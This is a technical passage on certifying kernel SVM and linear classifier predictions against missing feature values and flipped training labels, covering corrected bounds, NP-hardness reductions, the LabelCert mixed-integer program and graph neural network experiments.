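It is 1.14 at t = 0 and falls to its minimum of 1.05 at the two ends, so a certain model exists. The term-by-term bound uses t = −0.8 for the support vector at 1 and t = 0.8 for the one at −1. Both kernel values are then 0.445 and the bound is 0.65, so the test misses the certain model. The test is therefore only sufficient, although Zhen and colleagues list their RBF result among necessary and sufficient conditions.

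With many features, one missing value may hardly affect the kernel, but the errors in the separate terms add up. Suppose there are 5,000 features, γ = 1/5,000 and the missing value is always within 10 units of the corresponding value in every support vector. The missing feature then multiplies each kernel value by at least exp(−0.02), a change of at most about 2 percent. If the support vectors contribute 60 in favour of the example's class and 58 against it, the margin is 2, and an error of 2 percent in every term would be enough to eliminate it.

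Zhen and colleagues leave approximately certain models for kernel SVMs to future work, because their algorithms rely on linearity that no longer holds. We can still bound the excess loss by the trained model's largest possible loss on the incomplete examples, as we did for the linear SVM, because that argument does not rely on linearity in the missing values. Lemma 6.2 bounds this loss, and a bound below 1 can still be useful.

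In the example, the bound of 0.65 limits the excess loss to 0.35 when C = 1. The optimal w for any repair is then within √0.7, or about 0.84, of the trained one. Since k(x, x) = 1 for an RBF kernel, no score can change by more than 0.84, so any prediction with a score beyond ±0.84 is certain. The prediction at (0, 0), where the score is 1.14, is therefore certain, even though the test failed to find the certain model.

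### The arc-cosine kernel as a stand-in for neural networks

The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so finding an optimal model for even one repair is difficult. Zhen and colleagues therefore use an SVM whose kernel imitates a network. The simplest arc-cosine kernel depends only on the angle θ between two inputs and, up to a constant factor, equals π − θ. It imitates a very wide hidden layer in which each unit has random weights and outputs 1 if the input is on one side of a plane through the origin and 0 otherwise. The average number of units that output 1 for both inputs is proportional to π − θ. Applying this layer's transformation repeatedly imitates further layers.

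The network's hidden weights are random and stay fixed, and only its output layer is trained. A certain model for the SVM therefore applies to this simplified network, not to one in which every layer is trained.

The test again relies on Lemma 6.2, so we need the smallest and largest kernel values between an incomplete example and each support vector x_j. Zhen and colleagues derive them only for examples with a single missing value t. Let a be the value of x_j in the missing feature, b the inner product of the known features, c the length of x_j and d the sum of squares of the example's known features. The cosine of the angle is

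(at + b) / (c√(t² + d)).

If b is positive, the cosine rises until t = ad/b and falls afterwards, so the kernel value is largest at that point. The proof in the preprint derives this pattern correctly, but the turning point is then mislabeled as a minimum. Theorem 7.1 therefore swaps the largest and smallest kernel values, and the published version repeats the error.

The error makes the test unsound. In one counterexample, the complete positive examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and an incomplete positive example is (1, t). Each complete example gets a dual weight of 2/(3π) if C is at least that large. The theorem gives π as the smallest kernel value between the incomplete example and each support vector, so the lower bound on the incomplete example's margin is 4/3 and the test reports that a certain model exists. The actual margin is 1 when t is between −1 and 1, and it falls towards 2/3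 as t moves away from that range. The model trained on the complete examples is therefore optimal at t = 0 but not at t = 10.

The test is easy to repair. For a bounded range, we evaluate the kernel at both ends, and at t = ad/b if that point is within the range, then take the smallest and largest results. The restriction to one missing value is also unnecessary when the values are unbounded. With several missing values, a becomes the vector of x_j's values in those features. For positive b, the largest cosine is √(‖a‖² + b²/d)/c, and the cosine can get arbitrarily close to −‖a‖/c but no lower. For negative b, the smallest cosine is −√(‖a‖² + b²/d)/c, and the cosine can get arbitrarily close to ‖a‖/c but no higher.

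### Kernel experiments

Zhen and colleagues ran the polynomial and arc-cosine tests on the three datasets from which they had deleted values at random. The table shows the highest share of incomplete examples at which they report certain models, followed by the accuracy with mean imputation when 0.1 percent of examples are incomplete.

| Dataset | Linear | Polynomial | Arc-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
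| Gisette | 1% / 97.6 | 0.1% / 96.7 | None / 52.3 |
| Malware | 5% / 96.2 | 0.1% / 93.0 | None / 48.4 |
| TUANDROMD | 1% / 98.1 | 0.1% / 98.5 | None / 61.8 |

At a missing rate of 0.1 percent, only 14 examples in Gisette, five in TUANDROMD and two in Malware have missing values. Even so, the polynomial test succeeded on some corrupted versions of each dataset and failed on others. When it succeeded, every form of imputation gave the same accuracy, as expected when a certain model exists. The test took about as long as training after mean imputation. On Gisette, the times were 55.7 and 56.0 seconds, respectively.

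Zhen and colleagues report the failures as cases in which no certain model exists. But Theorem 6.1 is too strict, so failing the test does not prove that none exists. Some of the failures may be like the case with the score 2 + t²/2. In the versions where the polynomial test failed, accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between imputation methods. This fits that possibility but does not establish it because, as Zhen and colleagues point out, different models can make identical predictions on a test set.

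The polynomial test also found no certain model in any of the four classification datasets with naturally missing values. On Intel-Sensor, it took 55 minutes, compared with 50 for dropping the incomplete examples and training on the rest. The polynomial SVM's reported accuracies on Online Education and Breast Cancer are doubtful and may have been swapped. They are about 97 and 71 percent, whereas Zhen and colleagues' 2025 paper reports about 65 and 96 percent for linear SVMs on the same datasets.

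The arc-cosine results provide little evidence about neural networks, because the SVM's accuracy on Gisette is 52.3 percent, close to guessing between two classes. One possible cause is the kernel's definition. The paper defines it as θ, although Theorem 7.1 uses π − θ. With θ, the kernel value between an input and itself is 0, which is impossible for an inner product unless the input's image in the feature space is the zero vector. If the code used this definition, the SVM was not using a valid kernel.

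For the RBF kernel, Zhen and colleagues state only that the results resembled those for the arc-cosine kernel and omit the figures for lack of space. So the experiments do not show whether certain models are rare for RBF SVMs or whether the term-by-term bound is too loose to find them.

### What a tighter minimum would cost

We can tighten the bound by dividing the range of the missing value into pieces and bounding the margin on each. In the RBF example, the range is symmetric about 0, so we only need to consider the right half.

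| Range of t | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.03 |

Three pieces on each side are enough to prove that the margin always exceeds 1. This takes 11 evaluations of the bound if we include the pieces that we had to split again and don't use the symmetry.

A tighter bound on each piece reduces the number of splits. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) develops such a bound for Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic models built on kernels. A Gaussian process's mean prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, like an SVM's score. The paper bounds this sum as the test input varies within a box, and the same method applies when the varying input is an incomplete training example.

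Their bound keeps the terms of the sum together. For an RBF kernel, it works as follows:

1. Write each kernel value as exp(−γs), where s is the squared distance to the support vector.
2. Replace this curve with a straight line in s. A tangent lies below the curve and gives a lower bound for terms with positive weights. A chord lies above it on the relevant range and does the same for terms with negative weights.
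3. Add up the lines. The result is a quadratic function with a separate part for each feature, so we can minimise it exactly over the box, one missing value at a time.

All the terms now use the same value of t, and the only error comes from replacing curves with lines. In the example, with tangents at the middle of each range of squared distances, the bound on the whole range is 0.97 instead of 0.65. After one split, the bound is 1.03 on each half, so three evaluations are enough instead of 11.

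Patanè and colleagues give similar constructions for most commonly used kernels. They prove that the bounds converge to the true extremes as the boxes shrink, and they refine the bounds with a branch-and-bound search that reaches any chosen accuracy in a finite number of steps. Each step splits the box with the lowest bound and evaluates the model at a point in each new box. To test for a certain model, we can stop as soon as every bound is at least 1 or some point has a margin below 1. With an RBF kernel, a point with a margin below 1 proves that there is no certain model. The search might go on forever only if the minimum is exactly 1 and we don't allow a small tolerance.

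Another way to keep the terms together is to track the missing values symbolically, as ZORRO does with its error symbols. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), Ranzato and Zanella explain that the standard version of this takes too much computation for kernels because each nonlinear operation adds a new symbol. Even a quadratic kernel adds one for every support vector, and these extra symbols are of no use. Their method keeps one symbol per input feature and one more for all the approximation errors. They combine it with interval arithmetic to verify linear, polynomial and RBF classifiers against changes to the test input. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identified no other verification method for SVMs.

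Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes, but the worst-case running time of branch and bound is still exponential in the number of dimensions that vary, as *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) notes. For the certain-model test, that number is the count of missing values in a single example, not in the whole dataset, because we check each example separately. If every range must be split into eight pieces, 1,000 examples with one missing value each need 8,000 boxes, and each box takes one pass over the support vectors. A single example with five missing values could need about 33,000 boxes, and one with ten could need over a billion.

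## Which certification problems are proved hard

Branch and bound can take exponential time, but a slow algorithm does not prove that a problem is hard, since a faster one may exist. For a kernel SVM, deciding whether a prediction is certain means solving

min over D′ in U and α of ŷ · Σ_i α_i y′_i k(x′_i, x), subject to: α solves the SVM dual on D′.

Here x′_i and y′_i are the inputs and labels in D′. The outer problem is to choose a dataset, and the inner problem is to train the SVM on it. The objective is the trained SVM's score at x, multiplied by the original class. This is the bilevel problem from the first section, written out for the SVM.

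### Three sources of difficulty

A certification problem can be easy even when there are many possible datasets. In ridge regression with wrong labels, for example, a single sort finds the worst of millions of possible datasets.

A second difficulty is that the constraints include the training problem itself. Since SVM training is convex, we can replace this inner problem with its optimality conditions, which put each example in one of three states, depending on whether its dual weight is 0, C or in between. With n examples there are 3^n combinations of states, each with its own constraints. Ordinary training finds the right combination for a single dataset, but that combination can change when the dataset varies.

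Uncertain inputs add a third difficulty because kernel values are not convex functions of the inputs. This difficulty remains even if the model is fixed. In one of the earlier RBF examples, the margin of an incomplete data point was lowest in the middle of its range. Uncertain labels don't cause this difficulty because they leave the kernel matrix unchanged.

### What counts as a proof of hardness

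NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. We prove a problem NP-hard by translating each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem.

Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that bilevel linear programs, in which both the outer and the inner problem are linear, are NP-hard in general. They are hard because they can express yes-or-no choices, and with them many hard combinatorial problems. For example, suppose the outer variable u lies between 0 and 1, and the inner problem maximises v subject to v ≤ u and v ≤ 1 − u. The inner solution is the smaller of u and 1 − u, which is zero only if u is 0 or 1. An outer objective that penalises v heavily therefore forces u to be 0 or 1,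 although no constraint requires it.

This result does not prove that certifying an SVM is hard, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy. For example, the SVM with a very small C also leads to a bilevel problem, but we can solve it by sorting.

Writing a problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) does not prove it hard either, because this translates the new problem into a hard one, and a hardness proof needs the reverse. Even finding the largest number in a list can be written as a MILP. For example, Mohgaonkar and colleagues write the multi-class certified radius for small C as an integer program with one binary variable for each pair of training example and class, or 500,000 variables for CIFAR-10. They then show that sorting solves it in time on the order of Kn log n, where K is the number of classes.

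They also describe the exact SVM certificate by Sabanayagam and colleagues as NP-hard to compute because it solves a MILP. Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general, but this doesn't prove that the certification problem itself is hard.

### Making one particular class win

Mohgaonkar and colleagues claim that finding the fewest label changes that make one particular class win is NP-hard, even when C is small. They support the claim only with an integer program, which does not prove hardness. A reduction from the partition problem shows that the claim is correct if kernel values can be negative.

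Suppose four training examples are labeled with the target class, and their kernel values with the test input are −8, −7, −6 and −5. The target's score is then −26. Two rival classes each have 25 examples with kernel values of 0.5, so each has a score of 12.5. The adversary can change four labels.

Moving one of the four examples to a rival removes a negative value from the target's score and adds it to the rival's. The adversary has to use all four changes on these examples, because changing any of the others has too little effect. The target's score then rises to 0, so both rivals have to fall below 0, which requires each to receive values that sum to −13. The adversary can do this by giving −8 and −5 to one rival and −7 and −6 to the other. If it gives −8 and −7 to the same rival, the other's score is 1.5, which is too high.

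The adversary therefore has to divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. This partition problem is NP-complete, even when the numbers are all of similar size, which the construction requires. A linear kernel with one feature is enough to produce the kernel values.

With an RBF kernel, no kernel value is negative and the problem becomes easy. Every changed label should then go to the target class, since that raises the target's score and never raises a rival's. We can solve the problem as follows:

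1. Choose a level L from the scores that a rival can have after losing its examples with the largest kernel values, one at a time.
2. Relabel each rival's examples, largest kernel values first, until its score is at most L.
3. Relabel the remaining examples with the largest kernel values until the target's score exceeds L.

There are at most n + K levels to try, and the one that needs the fewest changes gives the exact answer. So the hardness result does not extend to RBF kernels.

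### Label changes that a linear classifier can fit

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an adversary who knows that the model will be a linear classifier but not how it will be trained. They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives a test input the class the adversary wants. This equals the smallest number of original labels that a linear classifier must disagree with to give the test input that class.

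They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof starts from the vertex-cover problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. For a graph with n vertices, the reduction creates inputs with n + 1 features:

- Each vertex i becomes an example with a 1 in feature i, zeros elsewhere and the label −1.
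- Each edge between i and j becomes an example with a 1 in features i, j and n + 1, zeros elsewhere and the label +1.
- The test input has a 1 in feature n + 1 only, and the adversary wants it classified as −1.

We start with a classifier without an offset. It classifies the test input as −1 only if w_{n+1} < 0. If the labels of vertices i and j are both unchanged, then w_i and w_j are negative too. An edge between them then has a negative score, w_i + w_j + w_{n+1}, although its label is +1. So for every edge, the adversary has to change the label of the edge or of one of its ends. If we replace each changed edge with one of its ends, the resulting vertices form a vertex cover no larger than the number of changes.

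Conversely, given a vertex cover, we change the labels of its vertices to +1. We give those vertices a weight of 3, and the other vertices and feature n + 1 a weight of −1. Each edge then scores at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the test input scores −1, so this classifier fits everything. The smallest number of label changes therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. For a triangle, this number is 2, with weights (3, 3, −1, −1).

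Gupta and colleagues allow the classifier to have an offset, which breaks the reduction. If every weight is 1 and the offset is −2, the vertices score −1, the edges score 1 and the test input scores −1, so no label has to change. We can repair the proof by adding n copies of the all-zero input with the label +1. Changing all n of these labels takes as many changes as covering the graph with every vertex. If at least one of them is unchanged, the offset b has to be positive. For an edge whose two vertices keep their labels, w_i, w_j and w_{n+1} are then all below −b, so the edge's score is below −2b, which gives the same contradiction. In the other direction, the weights above still work with an offset of ½.

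The theorem shows that certification can be hard even when the model is linear. Sorting worked for ridge regression because its score is a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights, but here the weights can vary along with the labels.

The reduction also needs many features, one for each vertex. If the number of features is fixed, we can list every way a linear classifier can split the training set, and the number of ways grows only polynomially with the number of examples. For instance, straight lines can label 100 points in a plane in at most 9,902 ways, out of 2^100 possible labelings.

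The theorem also does not establish that certifying an SVM is hard, because the number Gupta and colleagues define can be higher or lower than the number of label changes needed to flip an SVM's prediction. For example, a linear SVM without an offset, with C = 1 and positive examples at 1, 1 and 10, has a weight of 1. Changing the label of the example at 10 makes the weight −0.1 and flips every prediction. By their definition, however, a test input at 1 has a robustness of 3, because a negative weight fits the training labels only if all three are negative.

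For the opposite case, let the only training example be a positive one at (1, 0), and let the test input be (1, 5). The SVM has weights (1, 0) and classifies the test input as positive. But the weights (1, −1) also fit the training label and classify the test input as negative, so the robustness is 0.

This problem is hard for linear classifiers but trivial for the more flexible classifiers that use an RBF kernel, as long as all the inputs are distinct. The answer is then always 0, because the kernel matrix is invertible and so, whatever labels we choose for the training inputs and the test input, some RBF classifier fits them all.

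NP-hardness also does not rule out useful bounds. For a lower bound on the number of label changes needed, Gupta and colleagues split the training set into parts, solve a MILP for each part and add up the results. The sum cannot exceed the true minimum, because any classifier that gives the desired prediction disagrees with at least the minimum number of labels in each part. They get an upper bound from a modified training procedure and tested both bounds on 15 datasets. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier classify a particular 0 as a 4.

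### Choosing which examples to repair

Zhen and colleagues state that it is NP-hard to decide whether an incomplete example belongs to the minimal repair for a linear SVM, and to find a minimal repair for linear regression. Finding an almost minimal repair is therefore also NP-hard, because an almost minimal repair with a threshold of zero is a minimal repair.

An SVM's trained weights are unique, so we can treat them as a function of the missing values. An example belongs to the minimal repair exactly when, for some choice of the missing values in the other examples, changing its own missing values changes the weights. Finding the minimal repair is difficult because checking this condition may require searching through combinations of the other examples' missing values.

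This is a different question from whether one prediction is certain. In the first section's example on a line, the uncertain positive training point belongs to the minimal repair, yet the prediction at 5 is certain.

### The peak of a sum of kernels

The results so far concern labels or linear models. For missing features in a kernel SVM, the closest hardness result comes from statistics. Suppose an incomplete negative example lies among positive support vectors, and the model is fixed. The example's margin is

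−Σ_j α_j k(x′, x_j),

so the worst repair x′ is the point where the weighted sum of kernels is highest. With an RBF kernel this margin is always negative, so we know at once that the test for a certain model fails. But we need the height of the peak to compute the example's worst possible loss, which limits how far retraining can move the model. If there are negative support vectors too, even the test itself requires a search for the lowest margin.

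In statistics, the unweighted version of this problem is finding the mode, or highest peak, of a kernel density estimate, which is an average of kernels centred on the data points. Luo, Musco and Widdershoven (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduction for General KDE Mode Finding*, prove that finding the mode is NP-hard for the box kernel, which equals 1 if two points are at most 1 apart and 0 otherwise. For this kernel, the height of the peak is the largest fraction of the data points that fit in a ball of radius 1.

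The reduction starts from the problem of finding a clique, a set of k vertices that are all connected to each other, in a graph where every vertex has the same number of edges. Each vertex becomes a point with one coordinate per edge, equal to 1 if the edge touches the vertex and 0 otherwise. Connected vertices share a 1, so their points are closer than those of unconnected vertices. With three edges per vertex, the squared distance is 4 between connected vertices and 6 between unconnected ones. Three vertices that form a triangle fit in a ball with a squared radius of 4/3. If the graph has no triangle, any ball that contains three of the points has a squared radius of at least 14/9. After rescaling so that the smaller ball has radius 1, the peak reaches 3 only if there is a triangle. The same argument works for any k, so even finding the peak to within a relative error of 1/n is NP-hard.

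The proof does not cover the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, a case Luo and colleagues leave open. The proof relies on the box kernel's sudden drop from 1 to 0, because the two radii are very close when k is large. The box kernel is also not a valid kernel for an SVM. For points at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, its kernel matrix has rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and a determinant of −1, but a matrix of inner products cannot have a negative determinant.

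There is also some evidence that the Gaussian case is easier. *Finding the Mode of a Kernel Density Estimate* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds a point where the density estimate is within a chosen percentage of its peak. The algorithm projects the data onto a few random directions, which roughly preserves distances, searches for a peak there, and maps the result back by taking a weighted average of the original points. For a fixed percentage, the running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent of n grows only as a power of log n. If this approximation problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which most complexity theorists doubt.

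The algorithm does not rule out hardness at higher accuracy, because its running time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and the hardness proof for the box kernel concerns an error of only 1/n. The algorithm also assumes that all the kernels have equal, positive weights. The score of an SVM with support vectors from both classes is the difference of two sums, and a small percentage error in each sum can be larger than that difference.

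None of the works discussed here proves that certifying an RBF SVM's prediction is NP-hard, with either uncertain labels or uncertain features. For label changes, sorting solves the problem when C is small, so any such proof would have to use values of C large enough for the dual weights to vary.

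## Exact certificates for kernel SVMs with uncertain labels

Sorting finds the worst label changes for an SVM only when C is very small, because for larger C, changing one label can alter every dual weight. LabelCert (Sabanayagam et al., ICLR 2025) computes exact certificates for any C and any kernel. It converts the bilevel problem into a single mixed-integer linear program without approximation, so the program's optimum is the true worst-case score.

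Suppose at most r of the m training labels are wrong, and y′ is a possible set of labels. The inputs in the bilevel problem from the previous section are then fixed, and we minimise ŷ · Σ_i α_i y′_i k(x_i, x) over y′ and the dual weights α that training on y′ produces.

The SVM has no offset. Its dual may have several solutions, but they all give the same score, so the program can use any of them.

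### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

A solver can't directly use the constraint that α solves another optimisation problem. LabelCert replaces it with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for problems with inequality constraints. They add two numbers for each example, u_i for the lower limit on α_i and v_i for the upper limit. For the SVM dual, the conditions are:

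- stationarity: Σ_j y′_i y′_j α_j k(x_i, x_j) = 1 + u_i − v_i;
- feasibility: 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C, u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0;
- complementary slackness: u_i α_i = 0 and v_i (C − α_i) = 0.

The left side of the stationarity condition is the margin of example i. So u_i is the amount by which the margin exceeds 1, and v_i, the example's loss, is the amount by which it falls short of 1. The conditions restate the link between margins and dual weights from the first section as equations and inequalities.

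Replacing the training problem with its KKT conditions is exact because both have the same solutions. Training is convex, so any α that meets the KKT conditions is a global optimum. Sabanayagam and colleagues prove that every optimum also meets them by checking Slater's condition, which requires a point that strictly satisfies every constraint. Setting every α_i to C/2 gives such a point, whatever the labels are.

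If the training problem were not convex, the KKT conditions could also hold at saddle points and poor local optima. The program would then allow models that training might never produce, so it could fail to certify predictions that are certain.

### Making the products linear

The problem now has one level, but it still contains products of unknowns, with α_i y′_i in the objective and y′_i y′_j α_j in the stationarity condition. Because a label takes only two values, LabelCert can rewrite these products exactly.

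A binary variable b_i represents each label through y′_i = 2b_i − 1. The limit on the number of flips becomes Σ_i (1 − y_i y′_i) ≤ 2r, since each flipped label adds 2 to the sum. A new variable z_i then stands for α_i y′_i, with the constraints

−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − y′_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + y′_i) − α_i.

If y′_i = 1, the second constraint requires z_i to be at least α_i, so z_i = α_i. If y′_i = −1, it requires z_i to be at most −α_i, so z_i = −α_i. In both cases z_i = α_i y′_i, and every constraint is linear.

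The stationarity condition still contains y′_i z_j, the product of a two-valued variable and a continuous one. LabelCert introduces a variable R_ij for each of these products and constrains it in the same way. This technique fails for perturbed inputs, where the program contains products of two continuous variables.

### Large constants for the either-or conditions

Complementary slackness is an either-or condition, because u_i α_i = 0 means that u_i or α_i is zero. A common way to express this in a linear program is a "big-M" constraint, which uses a binary variable as a switch and a large constant M as a limit. LabelCert uses two switches for each example:

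- u_i ≤ M_i s_i and α_i ≤ C(1 − s_i);
- v_i ≤ N_i t_i and α_i ≥ C t_i.

If the switch s_i is 1, the dual weight α_i is 0 and the margin may exceed 1. If the switch t_i is 1, α_i is C and the margin may be below 1. If both switches are 0, the margin is exactly 1 and α_i can be anywhere between 0 and C. Both switches can't be 1, because α_i would have to be 0 and C at once.

The constants M_i and N_i must be large enough never to exclude a correctly trained model. Otherwise, the program may miss label changes that flip the prediction, making the certificate unsound. But very large constants slow the solver down, because it first lets the switches take fractional values. For example, if M_i is 1,000, setting s_i to 0.001 allows u_i to be 1 while α_i can still be almost C. The either-or condition then has little effect until the solver fixes the switch at 0 or 1.

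Finding good constants is difficult in general. For bilevel problems in which both levels are linear, Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) prove in *There's No Free Lunch* that neither of two natural ways to verify that a constant is large enough can run in polynomial time unless P = NP. They conclude that there is no hope of an efficient general method for computing valid constants either.

In *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, Buchheim (2023) points out that this conclusion doesn't follow and gives a polynomial-time method for computing valid constants. However, these constants can be exponentially large. For example, if the first of 30 variables is 1 and each of the others is twice the one before, the last is over 500 million, and a valid constant has to be at least that large.

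For the SVM, the limits on the dual weights provide much smaller constants. Since no dual weight exceeds C, the margin of example i lies between −B_i and B_i, where

B_i = C Σ_j |k(x_i, x_j)|.

The margin can therefore exceed 1 by at most B_i − 1 and fall short of it by at most B_i + 1. LabelCert uses these values for M_i and N_i. If every B_i is at most 1, no margin can exceed 1, which is the small-C case that we can solve by sorting.

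Smaller constants are valid, although Sabanayagam and colleagues describe these as the tightest possible. When the margin exceeds 1, the example's own dual weight is 0, so we can subtract C k(x_i, x_i) from M_i. When the margin is below 1, the example's own dual weight is C and adds C k(x_i, x_i) to the margin, so we can subtract 2C k(x_i, x_i) from N_i.

### The complete program

The program minimises ŷ · Σ_i z_i k(x_i, x) subject to these constraints for all i and j:

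- y′_i = 2b_i − 1 and Σ_i (1 − y_i y′_i) ≤ 2r;
- Σ_j R_ij k(x_i, x_j) = 1 + u_i − v_i;
- 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C, u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0;
- |z_i| ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − y′_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + y′_i) − α_i;
- |R_ij + z_j| ≤ C(1 + y′_i) and |R_ij − z_j| ≤ C(1 − y′_i);
- u_i ≤ M_i s_i, α_i ≤ C(1 − s_i), v_i ≤ N_i t_i and α_i ≥ C t_i;
- b_i, s_i and t_i are each 0 or 1.

The prediction is certain if and only if the minimum is above zero. There are 3m binary variables, one for each example's label and two for its switches, so 20 labeled examples need 60. If we trust some of the labels, we can fix their b_i in advance, which leaves two binary variables for each trusted example.

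There are also m² variables R_ij. We could replace them with m variables by factoring y′_i out of the margin of example i and treating the remaining sum as one factor, but the solver's bounds might then be looser.

The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. It then fixes one binary variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and repeats the process in each. To decide whether a prediction is certain, it can stop when the lower bound is above zero in every remaining branch, or when it finds an allowed set of labels for which the minimised score is zero or negative.

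### Two training points and one flip

Suppose the training points are at 0 and 1 on a line, both labeled +1, and the test point is at −1. We use an RBF kernel with γ = ln 2 and C = 1. The kernel value is ½ between the two training points, ½ between the test point and the training point at 0, and 1/16 between the test point and the training point at 1. If at most one label is wrong, there are three possible sets of labels.

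| Labels at 0 and 1 | Dual weights | Margins | Score at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | ⅔, ⅔ | 1, 1 | 0.375 |
| −1, +1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | −0.4375 |
| +1, −1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 0.4375 |

The minimum is −0.4375, so the prediction is not certain. If we trust the label at 0, only the first and last rows are possible, and the prediction is certain.

The last row shows why sorting fails for this value of C. If the dual weights stayed the same, flipping the farther label would lower the score from 0.375 to about 0.29. But retraining increases both dual weights, and the score rises to 0.4375.

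The solver has to find the dual weights. Each example can be in one of three states, so there are nine combinations for each set of labels and 27 in total. The constraints rule out all but three. For example, with labels −1 and +1, both margins can equal 1 only if both dual weights are 2, which is above C. Neither margin can exceed 1, because an example with a margin above 1 has a dual weight of 0, and the other example would then push its margin below zero.

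LabelCert's formulas give M_i = 0.5 and N_i = 2.5, while the tighter formulas give M_i = −0.5 and N_i = 0.5. The negative M_i means that no margin can exceed 1, so s_i must be 0. The tighter N_i is exactly the loss in the last two rows. If we set N_i to 0.4, the program would exclude both rows, leave only the original labels and wrongly certify the prediction.

The last two scores are equal and opposite because flipping every label changes the sign of every score. The products y′_i y′_j stay the same, so the dual weights do too. If m is even and half the labels may be wrong, flipping any half of them gives the opposite labels to flipping the other half. One of these two sets of labels must give a score that is zero or has the wrong sign, so no prediction by an SVM without an offset can be certain in this case.

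### One set of flips for the whole test set

So far, we have considered the worst set of label flips for each test point separately. But the learner trains only once, so an adversary who wants to change many predictions must use the same flips for all of them. LabelCert also has a collective certificate, which finds the largest number of test predictions that a single set of flips can change. The share of test predictions that stay the same in this worst case is the collective certified ratio.

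Suppose the example has a second test point at 2. Flipping the label at 0 changes only the prediction at −1, and flipping the label at 1 changes only the prediction at 2. Neither prediction is certain, but no single flip can change both, so the collective certified ratio is 50 percent.

The collective program keeps all the training constraints and adds a binary variable c_t for each test point t, which is 1 if the prediction changes. Let f_t be the new score and H_t = C Σ_i |k(x_i, t)| the largest value it could have. For a prediction that was originally positive, the constraints are

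f_t ≤ H_t(1 − c_t) and f_t ≥ −H_t c_t.

Setting c_t = 1 requires the new score to be zero or negative if the original prediction was positive, and zero or positive if it was negative. The program maximises the sum of the c_t, and with T test points it has 3m + T binary variables.

The collective ratio is more useful for estimating how much label errors could reduce a model's overall accuracy than for judging individual predictions. The true labels are a single dataset, so if at most r recorded labels are wrong, correcting them can change at most the share of predictions that the collective certificate leaves uncovered. Even a high ratio is little help to someone who relies on one particular prediction, because it doesn't show which predictions will survive.

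### Experiments on graphs

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using the features of each node and its neighbors. In a citation network, for instance, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Graph datasets like these suit LabelCert because few nodes have labels, and only labeled nodes add binary variables. The experiments used 10 labeled nodes per class, except on the citation network Citeseer, which had 20. They used each network's neural tangent kernel, so the results apply to infinitely wide networks. The researchers solved the programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

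One dataset consists of the two largest classes of Cora-ML, another citation network, and has 1,245 nodes. Only 20 of them are labeled, so a single flip changes 5 percent of the labels. With one flip, the individual certificates gave a certified accuracy of 79.1 percent for APPNP, a network that spreads predictions along the edges, and 52.8 percent for GraphSAGE, which combines each node's features with a summary of its neighbors'. An ordinary network that ignores the edges reached 22.7 percent. With four flips, no prediction was certain for any of the networks.

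The next table shows collective certified ratios, in percent, for different shares of flipped labels. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages features over neighbouring nodes, and SGC is a version without the non-linear activation. Polblogs is a network of political blogs, and the synthetic graphs have 200 nodes in two classes.

| Dataset and network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
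|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Cora-ML, GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Two-class Cora-ML, SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| Two-class Cora-ML, no graph | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| Two-class Citeseer, GCN | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| Polblogs, GCN | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
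| Synthetic, GCN | 85.7 | 67.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 34.7 | 2.9 |
| Synthetic, SGC | 93.5 | 88.9 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 1.2 |

On two-class Cora-ML with 20 percent of labels flipped, no prediction can be certified individually, but any single set of flips leaves at least 43.6 percent of the GCN's predictions unchanged. The individual certificates cover all unlabeled nodes, while the collective certificates cover a random sample of 50.

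Small differences between networks mean little, because each figure averages five random seeds and the standard deviation for the GCN on two-class Cora-ML is 10.7 points at the 10 percent level. The ranking of the networks also changes between datasets, but some patterns are clearer. On the synthetic graphs, SGC is 34 points ahead of GCN at 15 percent. Giving the graph more weight raised the certified ratio at small and medium budgets but lowered it at large ones. Adding layers mostly lowered the ratio or made little difference, even in networks with skip connections, which pass earlier features directly to later layers.

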